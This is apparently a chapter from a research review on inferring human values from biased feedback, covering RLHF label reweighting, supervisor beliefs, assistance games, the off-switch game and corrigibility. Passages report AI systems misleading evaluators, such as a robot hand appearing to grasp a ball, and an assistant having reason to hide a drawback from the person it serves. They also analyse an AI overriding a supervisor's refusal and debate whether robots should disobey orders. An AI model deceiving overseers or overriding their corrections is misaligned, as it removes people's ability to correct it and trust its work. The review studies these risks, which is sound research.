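| 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | Any | 0.2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Xing proves that, for any set of values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the labels exactly, so a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind cannot resolve this ambiguity. Ruling out defaults helps only partly, because the majorities would then show which answer in each pair is better but not how much better. The result is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's, with attention and defaults taking the place of the planner.

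Disagreement between raters adds a further ambiguity. Suppose half of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters then split evenly on every pair, as they would if half ranked the answers B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. B is everyone's second choice in the first case and A is in the second, so a developer looking for a compromise would want to know which case applies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that developers cannot detect such a mixture of views from labels on pairs and need rankings of at least three answers.

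#### Do real votes break the cycle condition?

Xing tested the cycle condition on ChatbotArena votes from 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

Any set of scores would leave at least 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Chance alone would produce some inconsistency, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and the probability of a share at least as large as the real one was 0.8%.

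This is fairly good evidence that no single set of scores explains the votes, but the best set comes close, losing about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after a rough correction for chance. The evidence is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side, which raises the probability of a chance result to 6%. The test also does not show that limited attention is the cause, because combining data from different users and questions could create the same inconsistency. Xing did not test whether any model ranked above a better one.

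Evidence other than the labels, such as response times, could help. Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

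Xing recommends recording response times for chatbot comparisons too, but these times may not reveal hidden differences. In the bar task, people responded quickly when the difference was large because it was easy to see. A rater who overlooks a made-up notice period may also respond quickly because nothing seems wrong.

### What added assumptions can do

Further progress requires an assumption about how people choose, even for methods that estimate bias label by label. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a wrong assumption can do harm. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An AI that knows people underestimate how long work takes will infer that the student wanted to finish on time, but one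 that assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasure may infer that the student enjoys late-night writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

#### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead of choosing it in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, then searched for the values that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot reveal both the bias and the values, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption still allows the possibility that the person has the opposite values and consistently acts against them. They therefore also assumed either that the person's planning was close to optimal or that the AI already knew what the person valued in some of the tasks.

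They tested both versions on 12 simulated people moving around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the 12 also acted with random noise. The score below is the reward an AI would earn by acting on the values it inferred, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all 12.

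| How the AI explained the behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed the person was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed the person chose better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known values | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner and values together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but only with the extra assumptions. The best method used 8,000 examples of behaviour and needed data on the person's values for 7,000 of them. For chatbots, somebody would have to supply those values, perhaps by asking experts to judge a large set of answers carefully.

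Replacing exact calculations with a neural network also lowered scores. When the person really was optimal, an exact model of optimal planning scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. But the exact model scored only 8.7% when the person was more likely to choose better actions but didn't always choose the best one, so exact calculation is no advantage if the model describes the wrong kind of person. The study used only simulated people, and neural networks have improved greatly since 2019.

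#### Why a biased person can be more informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that an AI can sometimes learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. If answer A is better than answer B, a perfectly rational person picks A every time, whether it is better by 1 or by 5. A person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time in the first case and more than 99% in the second, so the AI can infer how strongly she prefers A from how often she mistakenly picks B.

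Systematic biases can be informative for a similar reason. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic, and the AI has to work out which of four sets of preferences the driver has. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in much the same way under all four, but a short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by leaving the road. The AI gave the true preferences a probability of about 50% after observing the most short-sighted driver, but only about 25%, no better than guessing, after observing the far-sighted one.

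Both figures depend on the AI knowing how far ahead the driver plans. Chan and colleagues also tested an AI that wrongly treated several kinds of biased people as merely inconsistent, which is the usual assumption in reward learning. Learning from their behaviour could leave this AI with a worse guess than it started with. An AI that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that made the usual assumption.

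Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody knows real people's true values independently of what those people say and do. They could also vary the strength of the informative biases, and only some strengths made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. The benefit would disappear if people didn't follow the training closely enough for the AI to model their behaviour.

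#### How accurate must the model of the person be?

No model of human bias will be perfect, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model can distort the values an AI infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the distortion can be very large in the worst case, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any record of behaviour and any assumed model, they construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by as little as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred values is more than half the largest possible.

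The construction is artificial, because the person departs from the model only at the exact actions on record. Turning the wheel by 10.0 degrees would be very likely, for example, and turning it by 10.1 degrees very unlikely. Under a smoother relationship between values and behaviour, Hong and colleagues prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in values ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of behaviour

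They measure the model's error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to values. Halving the model's error halves this upper limit.

The required smoothness rules out certain reversals. If making chocolate more valuable leads someone to choose vanilla less often, increasing its value further must not lead her to choose vanilla more often. Many kinds of bias seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which it fails. They also assume that no other values fit the data as well as the true ones, so they set aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

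Hong and colleagues tested the more hopeful result with a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. They combined ten people's play into one model of human behaviour. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The researchers then gave the AI a series of models, ranging from near-optimal play to an accurate imitation of the players. As the models became more accurate, the AI's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily. The AI had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, which is much easier than learning what people value in an answer.

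Supervisors may also be learning the task themselves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners whose average performance eventually matches that of the best fixed strategy. In general, an observer can infer which action such a learner prefers in each situation, but not how it ranks the others. Under stronger assumptions about the learner's mistakes, the observer can also estimate the actions' values. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how often the learner encounters each situation.

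#### Choosing when several explanations remain

An AI sometimes has to act before anyone can tell which explanation of the feedback is right. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose keeping every set of values that fits the feedback and choosing the option that performs best in the worst case. Suppose 55% of raters choose answer A over answer B, and two explanations remain: either A is better by 4, or B is better by 1 and A gained votes from being the default. Choosing A risks a loss of 1 and choosing B risks a loss of 4, so the cautious choice is A.

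That choice still depends on which explanations the developer allows. If one of them is that B is better by 10, with β = 0.1 and a default of 1.2 in favour of A, the labels would look the same but the cautious choice would be B. With no restrictions on what people might value, caution offers little protection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an AI then does, some set of values would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

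## Can an AI detect and discount biased judgements?

An AI cannot tell from labels alone which ones are biased, so it needs other information to discount them. It can check each label for signs of the many common errors of judgement that psychologists have documented. It can also consider what a supervisor saw and expected when she gave her feedback, or vary what she sees and observe how her choices change.

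### Giving suspect labels less weight

A standard reward model uses the same rationality parameter, β, for every label. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give each label its own. They illustrate the idea with a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A label from somebody who made this mistake should count for less than one from somebody who avoided it.

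For each label, an AI judge estimates D, the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The label's weight is then:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k controls how sharply the weight falls as D passes θ. On their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.40 and k = 30. A label with D = 0.30 gets a weight of 0.95, and a label with D = 0.50 gets 0.05. With k = 5, the same labels would get weights of 0.62 and 0.38.

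The reward model's penalty for each label becomes −ln(logistic(β × (score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))). If β is close to zero, the penalty is about 0.69 whatever the scores are, so the label has almost no effect on training.

Suppose three raters choose the biased answer about Linda and one chooses the sound answer. If D is 0.50 for each biased label and 0.30 for the sound one, the three biased labels have a combined weight of 0.14 and the sound label has a weight of 0.95, so the reward model will learn to prefer the sound answer. With any fixed β, it would learn to prefer the biased answer. The best-fitting scores would put that answer ahead by ln(3)/β, which is 1.1 points if β = 1 and 11 points if β = 0.1, so changing β would change only the size of the gap.

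#### How well did it work?

The larger dataset contained about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to reveal 29 kinds of bias. The researchers kept only the least and most biased options for each question. They simulated biased raters by labelling the most biased option as preferred more often than the other, then trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on these labels. Before this training, the model chose the least biased option 42.4% of the time on 2,900 questions held back for testing.

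| Biased labels for each sound label | Sound answers after training with β = 1 | Sound answers after training with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When there were three biased labels for each sound one, other fixed values of β and randomly chosen weights did about as badly as β = 1. The adjusted weights did not significantly lower the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness. They also improved a second model from 45.8% to 60.0%.

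Weighting labels works better when D describes the chosen answer rather than the question. Some earlier work, including a method by Singhal and colleagues, set β according to how difficult a comparison seemed. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, Horter and colleagues tried weighting labels only by how likely the question was to provoke a bias. The trained model gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%), because this method lowers the weight of a question's sound and biased labels alike, and the biased labels remain the majority. Weighting by the chosen answer raised the rate to 54.6%.

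These results depend on the AI judge recognising each bias. The researchers had the judge compare the two answers in both orders, because models can favour whichever comes first. They also gave it 20 annotated examples of each kind of bias. If the judge was consistently wrong about one kind, they reversed its scores for that kind. After this calibration, it identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. On the 21 kinds of bias where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, the trained model gained more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β. On the four kinds where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that even these poor judgements did no further harm, but training with a fixed β had already reduced overall accuracy to about 2%, so it could hardly fall further.

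The questions also made the judge's task unusually simple. Only one of the two options was biased, so a judge that could identify it had in effect answered the question. The study did not report the obvious comparison, which would be to ignore the human labels and train on the judge's own choices. Human labels would be more useful where they contain information the judge lacks, but these questions did not test such cases.

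Reducing the weight of a biased label can cancel its influence but cannot reverse the label. In the simulations, every question had at least one sound label, so the reward model could learn from that label once the biased ones lost their influence. If all the raters choose the same biased answer, reducing the weights leaves the reward model with little to learn from.

### What did the supervisor think had happened?

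Feedback can also mislead an AI when the supervisor is wrong about what the AI did. In a 2017 example by Amodei and colleagues, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgement of what the supervisor believed had happened. The AI would then learn that she values grasping the ball rather than putting a hand in front of it.

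A supervisor can also penalise a good action because she cannot see its effect. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer while a human evaluator sees only a log file. Suppose the agent installs a program successfully without writing anything to the log. The evaluator values a successful installation at 10 and a failed one at 0, but the empty log makes her think the chance of success is only 30%, so she gives a score of 3. If the agent writes a long report, she can see that the installation succeeded, but she gives it 8 instead of 10 because she dislikes reading the report. The agent learns to write long reports even though she would have preferred a successful installation without one, which the paper calls overjustification.

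An AI that knew about the 30% could correct the mistake. It would divide 3 by 0.3 and find that she values success at 10 and the report at -2. But if it thought she had put the chance of success at 60%, it would infer that she values success at 5 and the report at 3, and conclude that she enjoys reading long reports. In this example, the AI gets the ranking right only if it estimates her belief at below 37.5%.

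Lang and Forré describe the general case with two sums over the features a supervisor cares about:

- true value = sum of (how strongly each feature is present × how much she values it)
- feedback = sum of (how strongly she believes each feature is present × how much she values it)

In one of their examples, a supervisor gives 10 points to a working program in which she sees no fault, and −20 to a similar program in which she notices a security flaw. The AI can infer that the flaw is worth −30. If it knows that she missed the same flaw in the first program, it can lower that program's value from 10 to −20. But if she had never noticed a security flaw in any program, her feedback would not show how much she minds them, and a reward function that favoured such flaws would fit her feedback as well as one that penalised them.

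A supervisor can miss some faults, but she must recognise each kind at least some of the time. This approach also needs an AI that can already identify which faults are present, including the ones she missed.

Nobody can list all the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model instead. The developer would train a simple scoring function to predict the supervisor's feedback from a representation of what she understood, then apply the same function to a representation of what actually happened. To approximate her understanding, the developer could give the model only the information she saw. This may be enough if she lacked information but not if she lacked expertise, in which case they suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this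 simulation of human beliefs the most speculative part of their proposal, and they did not test it.

#### Expectations about the AI's abilities

Supervisors may also judge an action by what they expect the AI to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose a quick arrival is worth 10, a slow one 6 and driving off the cliff −100. The cliff route is better only if the chance of falling is below 3.6%. A rater who thinks it is 1% will prefer the cliff route. If the trained car falls 10% of the time, that route will be worth −1 on average, compared with 6 for the safer one.

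Dandekar and colleagues model such preferences by adding up the advantage of each action on each path, which is how much better the action is than the AI's usual behaviour. They calculate advantages from the behaviour the rater expects of the AI after training. If she expects perfect behaviour, the model becomes the regret rule that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to teach people.

In a simulation, an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and it sometimes acted at random. The simulated raters either assumed that it never acted at random or knew how often it did. The table shows the average reward the agent earned after training on their preferences.

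| Share of moves that were random | Raters who assumed none were | Raters who knew the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate expectations helped a little when the agent was unreliable, because raters who assumed perfect control taught it to walk too close to the cliff. But at 10%, the agent did better with raters who overestimated it. Accurate beliefs about an AI's abilities therefore don't always produce the best training labels.

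The researchers also tested whether real people's expectations affect their preferences. They recruited 259 people and analysed the answers of 138, after excluding those who failed attention and data-quality checks and a few others to make the groups equal in size. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, another watched it swerve and crash, and a third saw neither video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious.

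People who saw a video of the car crashing preferred cautious driving more than those who saw it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were chosen at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the more cautious average. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis included only answers people gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels could differ.

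This suggests that, instead of estimating each rater's beliefs, developers could simply show raters how the AI currently behaves before they judge it. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also manipulate raters this way, for example by hiding the AI's failures, so they recommend choosing examples that represent its actual behaviour. They have not yet tested whether an AI trained on the resulting human labels performs better.

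### Exposing a bias by changing the outcome

An AI may be able to detect a bias more directly if it can change what a person experiences. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. She updates her estimates after each outcome. To choose next, she draws a random success rate for each option from the range she considers plausible, and picks the option with the highest draw. The AI sees her choices but not the outcomes.

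Suppose the user recognises 75% of successes and mistakes 15% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 60% of the time will seem to her to succeed 0.75 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 51% of the time. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 51% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish these two users from their choices alone, however many choices they make.

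Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the more she trusts an option, the more of its failures she perceives as successes. This can keep her choosing a poor option indefinitely, but the AI can test for the bias by making her preferred option fail repeatedly and seeing whether she abandons it.

Suppose a user's initial belief is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so she expects the option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, she would lower her estimate to 23% (5 out of 22) if she were unbiased. If she perceived every failure as a success, she would raise it to 95% (21 out of 22). She would then probably choose the option again, while an unbiased user would probably try another.

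In simulations, the AI could distinguish biased from unbiased users with 95% accuracy after 16 rounds when it controlled both the choices and the outcomes. When users chose freely, it took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced about 10 forced failures instead of 16.

The biased users in this test were extreme, initially noticing fewer than one failure in 3,000. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that users initially noticed about one failure in nine, the test with free choices did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds, while the test with forced choices still did so in about 24. However, forcing failures does not reveal every kind of bias. A user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success will respond to forced failures just as an unbiased user would.

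The researchers then gave records of simulated choices to Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and asked it to identify the biased users. Without forced failures, it was right about half the time. With forced choices and failures, it was right up to 68% of the time. Its confidence scores were more informative than its verdicts. At their best, they ranked a biased user above an unbiased one 92% of the time, so the model could order users by how suspicious they looked but was bad at choosing the cutoff for calling them biased.

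Biechy and colleagues did not test the method on people and do not recommend using it in its current form. They say that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They also warn that a user who sticks to her belief may be right. They recommend low-stakes tests with people who have agreed to take part, using verifiable contrary evidence.

Such a test for raters might use answers with real errors, so the developer would not need to fabricate any outcome. The developer could show a rater several confidently worded answers about leases, reveal which notice periods were made up, and see whether she checks the next answer more carefully. If she doesn't, the developer would still have to establish that she ignored the evidence and was not simply tired.

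### What if the AI judge is biased too?

An AI judge may have learned the same biases as the people it is meant to correct. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Gemma, a Google model, choose between answers according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. They then fitted a reward model to these choices, scoring answers on a list of behaviours and learning a weight for each. The weight for sycophancy was positive, meaning Gemma's choices rewarded it even though the constitution discourages it.

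AI judges can also have biases that most people do not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models that predict human preferences, using pairs of answers each designed to isolate one superficial feature. The models' preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of the comparisons. Disagreement between such a model and a rater is therefore only weak evidence that the rater is biased.

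Horter and colleagues argue that AI models do not face the time pressure that makes people rely on mental shortcuts. They also expect models to recognise biases better than they avoid them, because the training data probably includes descriptions of biases. The results give this some support, because the judge recognised biased answers much more often than the untrained model avoided them. But the judge was a different version of the model and had been calibrated with annotated examples. Descriptions of the Linda puzzle are also much easier to find than descriptions of how a confident tone affects judgements of tenancy law.

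Restricting what a reward model can learn is a partial safeguard. *From Constitutions to Control* also tests a version in which undesirable behaviours cannot have positive weights and desirable ones cannot have negative weights. If sycophancy is classed as undesirable, it can never raise an answer's score, even if sycophantic answers were labelled as better. People still have to decide which behaviours are undesirable, and the constraint does not address biases that nobody has identified.

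### Correcting an error or overriding a preference?

Even an accurate AI judge could discount a preference that the rater holds. Suppose a tenant has spent a lot of money decorating her flat and prefers an answer that helps her stay. An AI judge might attribute this to the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. But she may have grown attached to her home. If the AI reduces the weight of her label, the reward model will learn less about what she wants, and nobody will tell her.

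Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only in situations where psychological experiments have long shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a model that inherits human biases may pass them on to users who accept its answers with little questioning.

This reply is convincing for the Linda puzzle, where logic shows that one answer is wrong whatever the rater values. It is less convincing where the right answer depends on the rater's aims. Experiments showing that people often make a certain kind of mistake do not establish that a particular rater made it. The formula also applies beyond well-established cases, because it reduces the weight of any label that the AI judge rates as suspicious. If one group of raters has values that the judge tends to misclassify as bias, that group's labels will have less influence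 on the reward model.

When D is high, a developer could instead show the rater the suspected problem and ask her again. If she changes her mind, her new label can replace the old one. If she understands the problem and still prefers her original choice, the developer has a reason to keep her label at full weight.

This would also provide evidence missing from the current studies. Only one of the methods described here, showing people how an AI behaves, has been tried on recruited participants, and that experiment measured whether their preferences changed, not whether they became more accurate. A direct test would measure how often raters withdraw the labels that an AI judge proposes to discount. Because people may defer to an AI's criticism even when it is wrong, the test should also include challenges to some labels that experts consider sound. If raters withdrew those just as readily,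 their agreement with the AI would not show that it had found a real bias.

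## When should an AI ask, defer or disagree?

A developer can show a rater a suspected mistake and ask her again only while she is available. Once she has left, the developer can do little more than reweight her labels. An AI that works alongside a person has more options. It can ask her what she wants, wait for her approval, tell her that it disagrees, or act on its own judgement.

### One goal that only the person knows

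Researchers study these choices using assistance games, which Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced under other names. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a game between a person and an assistant who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's goal, which only she knows. The assistant chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far, including what she has done. It aims to maximize the total reward, averaged over the goals she might have.

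RLHF separates learning what people want from acting on it. Developers usually stop updating the reward model before they train the chatbot on it, so nothing the chatbot learns from a user can change how that model scores its answers. Laidlaw and colleagues add that training on ratings of single answers discourages a chatbot from asking for clarification. In an assistance game, the assistant is still learning what the person wants while it helps her, so a question can be worth asking.

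Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write to her landlord, and the chatbot doesn't know whether she wants to leave early or negotiate a lower rent. The right letter is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth nothing, and having to answer a question reduces the value by 1. If both aims are equally likely, guessing is worth 5 on average and asking is worth 9. If the chatbot is already 95% sure, guessing is worth 9.5, which is better than asking. It could also look up the notice period first, which she needs for either letter, and ask about her aim only when it has to start writing.

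In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah, Freire and colleagues argue that this combination of learning and acting serves people better than learning a reward first. They also show that, once the assistant has a fixed model of how the person behaves, finding its best strategy is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a standard kind of planning problem in which a single decision-maker has to act without seeing everything that matters, in this case the person's goal.

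Another advantage, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, is that the assistant gains nothing by tricking the person into approving bad work, because its reward depends on her real goal. That removes one incentive to deceive her, but others can remain. *Observation Interference* (2024) extends assistance games to cases where neither player sees everything, and finds that a person who chooses noisily can give even a well-meaning assistant a reason to hide information from her. For example, option A may be better than option B by 1 point, but look better by 3 if she doesn't know about one of A's drawbacks. With β = 1, she picks A 73% of the time if she knows about the drawback and 95% if she doesn't, so an assistant that cared only about the outcome would not tell her about it.

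### What is a policy-conditioned belief?

Zeng and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for "policy-conditioned belief", one of two ways they hope an AI will correct human biases. They use the phrase once and do not define it. In an assistance game, it most plausibly means the AI's belief about how the person will act, given the AI's own policy.

The condition matters because people adapt to the assistant they have. A tenant who knows that her chatbot asks about anything unclear can send it a short message. If she knows that it never asks, she will spell out the details. A detail missing from her message may therefore mean that she expected a question in the first case, but in the second it probably means that she thought the detail did not matter. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simpler model, in which the person's behaviour depends on her goal and the current situation but not on the assistant's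 policy.

On this reading, a policy-conditioned belief is a prediction about a supervisor and does not by itself correct her. If the prediction includes her typical mistakes, the AI can allow for them when interpreting her actions. But the AI cannot learn what those mistakes are from her behaviour alone.

### When is it better to defer?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) isolates the decision to defer. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting a person decide whether to allow it. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives, because she will allow the good actions and stop the bad ones.

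Real supervisors do make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the supervisor gives the wrong verdict at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Doing nothing is worth 0. The other two options are worth:

- acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

With p = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6 − 10e, so deferring is better when e is below 0.4. With p = 0.9, the limit falls to 0.1.

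| | Value if p = 0.6 | Value if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2 | 8 |
| Defer to a supervisor who is wrong 10% of the time | 5 | 8 |
| Defer to a supervisor who is wrong 20% of the time | 4 | 7 |
| Defer to a supervisor who is wrong 40% of the time | 2 | 5 |

In general, deferring beats acting when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the supervisor is wrong less often than the AI would be if it went ahead. This comparison of error rates works only because a good action gains as much as a bad one loses. If a bad action lost 100 instead of 10, then at p = 0.9 acting would be worth −1 and deferring 9 − 19e. Deferring would then be the best option if the supervisor was wrong less than about 47% of the time, so even a poor supervisor is worth consulting about an action that could do great damage.

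### The dispute over obedience

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what she wants and acts on it can do better than one that carries out her orders literally. An order is evidence about her preferences, and a robot that has seen many of her earlier orders may be able to tell that the latest one is a mistake. If it obeys anyway, it gives up the value it could have gained for her by disobeying.

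The opposing worry is that the AI's confidence may come from a mistaken belief. Suppose the AI believes that p is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, and the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time. The AI calculates an expected payoff of 8 for acting and 7 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected payoffs are 2 for acting and 4 for deferring. Because the AI overestimated p, it skipped the check that could have caught its error.

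Asking first does not help if the AI treats the supervisor's answer as just one more piece of evidence and is confident enough to act whatever she says. If an AI starts at 90% and she says no, it will lower its estimate to 69% by Bayes' rule, conclude that acting is still worth 3.8, and override her. Had it started from the correct estimate of 60%, it would have ended at 27%, where acting is worth −4.5.

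The two positions differ more over how often an AI's confidence is justified than over the mathematics. In this example, suppose an AI that reports 90% confidence is justified in doing so half the time and should have said 60% the other half. Acting is then worth 5 on average and deferring 5.5. Acting is better only if the confidence is justified in more than two-thirds of cases. Xu and colleagues found a language model that was about as confident when wrong as when right, which is a reason for caution. Milli and colleagues found that a robot performs worse when it is wrong about what matters to the person or how rational she is. They suggest that robots should decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

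#### A robot that cannot be corrected

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* ("corrigible" means open to correction), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show how this failure can arise even when the robot always watches the person before it acts. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. After two blocks, the first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, so she places a block at the side.

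The robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. Somebody who wanted the first shape would have to place a block at the side, but somebody who wanted the second could have started with either block, so the robot expects a side placement from her only half the time. If its initial belief in the first shape was b, the belief becomes:

updated belief = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 30%, the robot's updated belief is only 46%, so it places its own block on top and finishes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have been certain she wanted the second shape and would have finished that. Whenever b is below one-third, she cannot get the shape she wants, wherever she puts her block. Making her more reliable would not help, because the calculation already assumes she builds perfectly.

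Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the person chooses her block knowing that the robot is watching. If she wanted the second shape, she could make that clear by placing her block on top, and she would lose nothing by doing so. If she places it at the side instead, the robot should conclude that she wants the first shape, however unlikely it had thought that was. They prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it.

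Few real tasks are likely to meet both conditions. The solution also works perfectly only if the person is perfectly rational, and the analysis shows that she may have to be extremely reliable when the robot starts out nearly certain of the wrong goal. A person who does not realise that her choice of block is a message may send the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot is still more responsive to what people do than one that does not account for possible signals. They tested it only in calculations for the block example, so it is not known whether people would find it easier to correct. The robot also cannot learn the right goal from a signal if that goal is not on its list of possibilities.

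### What if the supervisor is still learning what she wants?

So far the person has known her own goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. A simulated person faces four options, each of which yields 1 point with a fixed probability that she does not know. In each of 50 rounds she suggests an option, a robot chooses one (not necessarily hers), and she sees whether it yields a point. The robot never sees the results, so it can learn which options are good for her only from the suggestions she makes as she learns.

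The researchers trained one robot for each way of learning. They also trained a robot that assumed she already knew the best option and sometimes chose another by mistake, which is close to the usual assumption in reward learning. The table shows how many points each robot added or lost compared with leaving her alone.

| How the simulated person learned | Robot with the right model of her learning | Robot that treated her as merely noisy |
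|---|---|---|
| Usually chose what had paid best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeated a choice after a win, switched after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Chose each option as often as it seemed likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gave extra credit to options she was unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Followed a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five learners, the robot that treated the person as merely noisy was worse than no help at all. (The small loss in the last row of the middle column arose because the researchers' training method found only approximately optimal robots.)

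Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that takes a person's most frequent suggestion as her preference can permanently trap someone who is still learning what she likes in a bad choice. Suppose she is choosing between two cafés, and her first visit to the better one happens to go badly, so she suggests the other. The robot will keep booking the other café, and she will never find out that she was unlucky. In a version where the robot could either choose for her or let her choose, their better robots first tried the options on her behalf, then watched which one she picked, and stuck with that one.

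The people who learned best alone were not the easiest for the robot to help. Someone who switches options after every loss never settles on the best one, so she does badly alone. But the robot can infer from each of her suggestions whether she won the previous round. With the right robot, she fell short of the score from always choosing the best option by an average of 3.5 points, close to the 3.2-point shortfall of the best learner working alone. Across 12 variants of these strategies, the more a person's early suggestions revealed about the best option, the smaller the shortfall with the robot's help (a correlation of −0.82).

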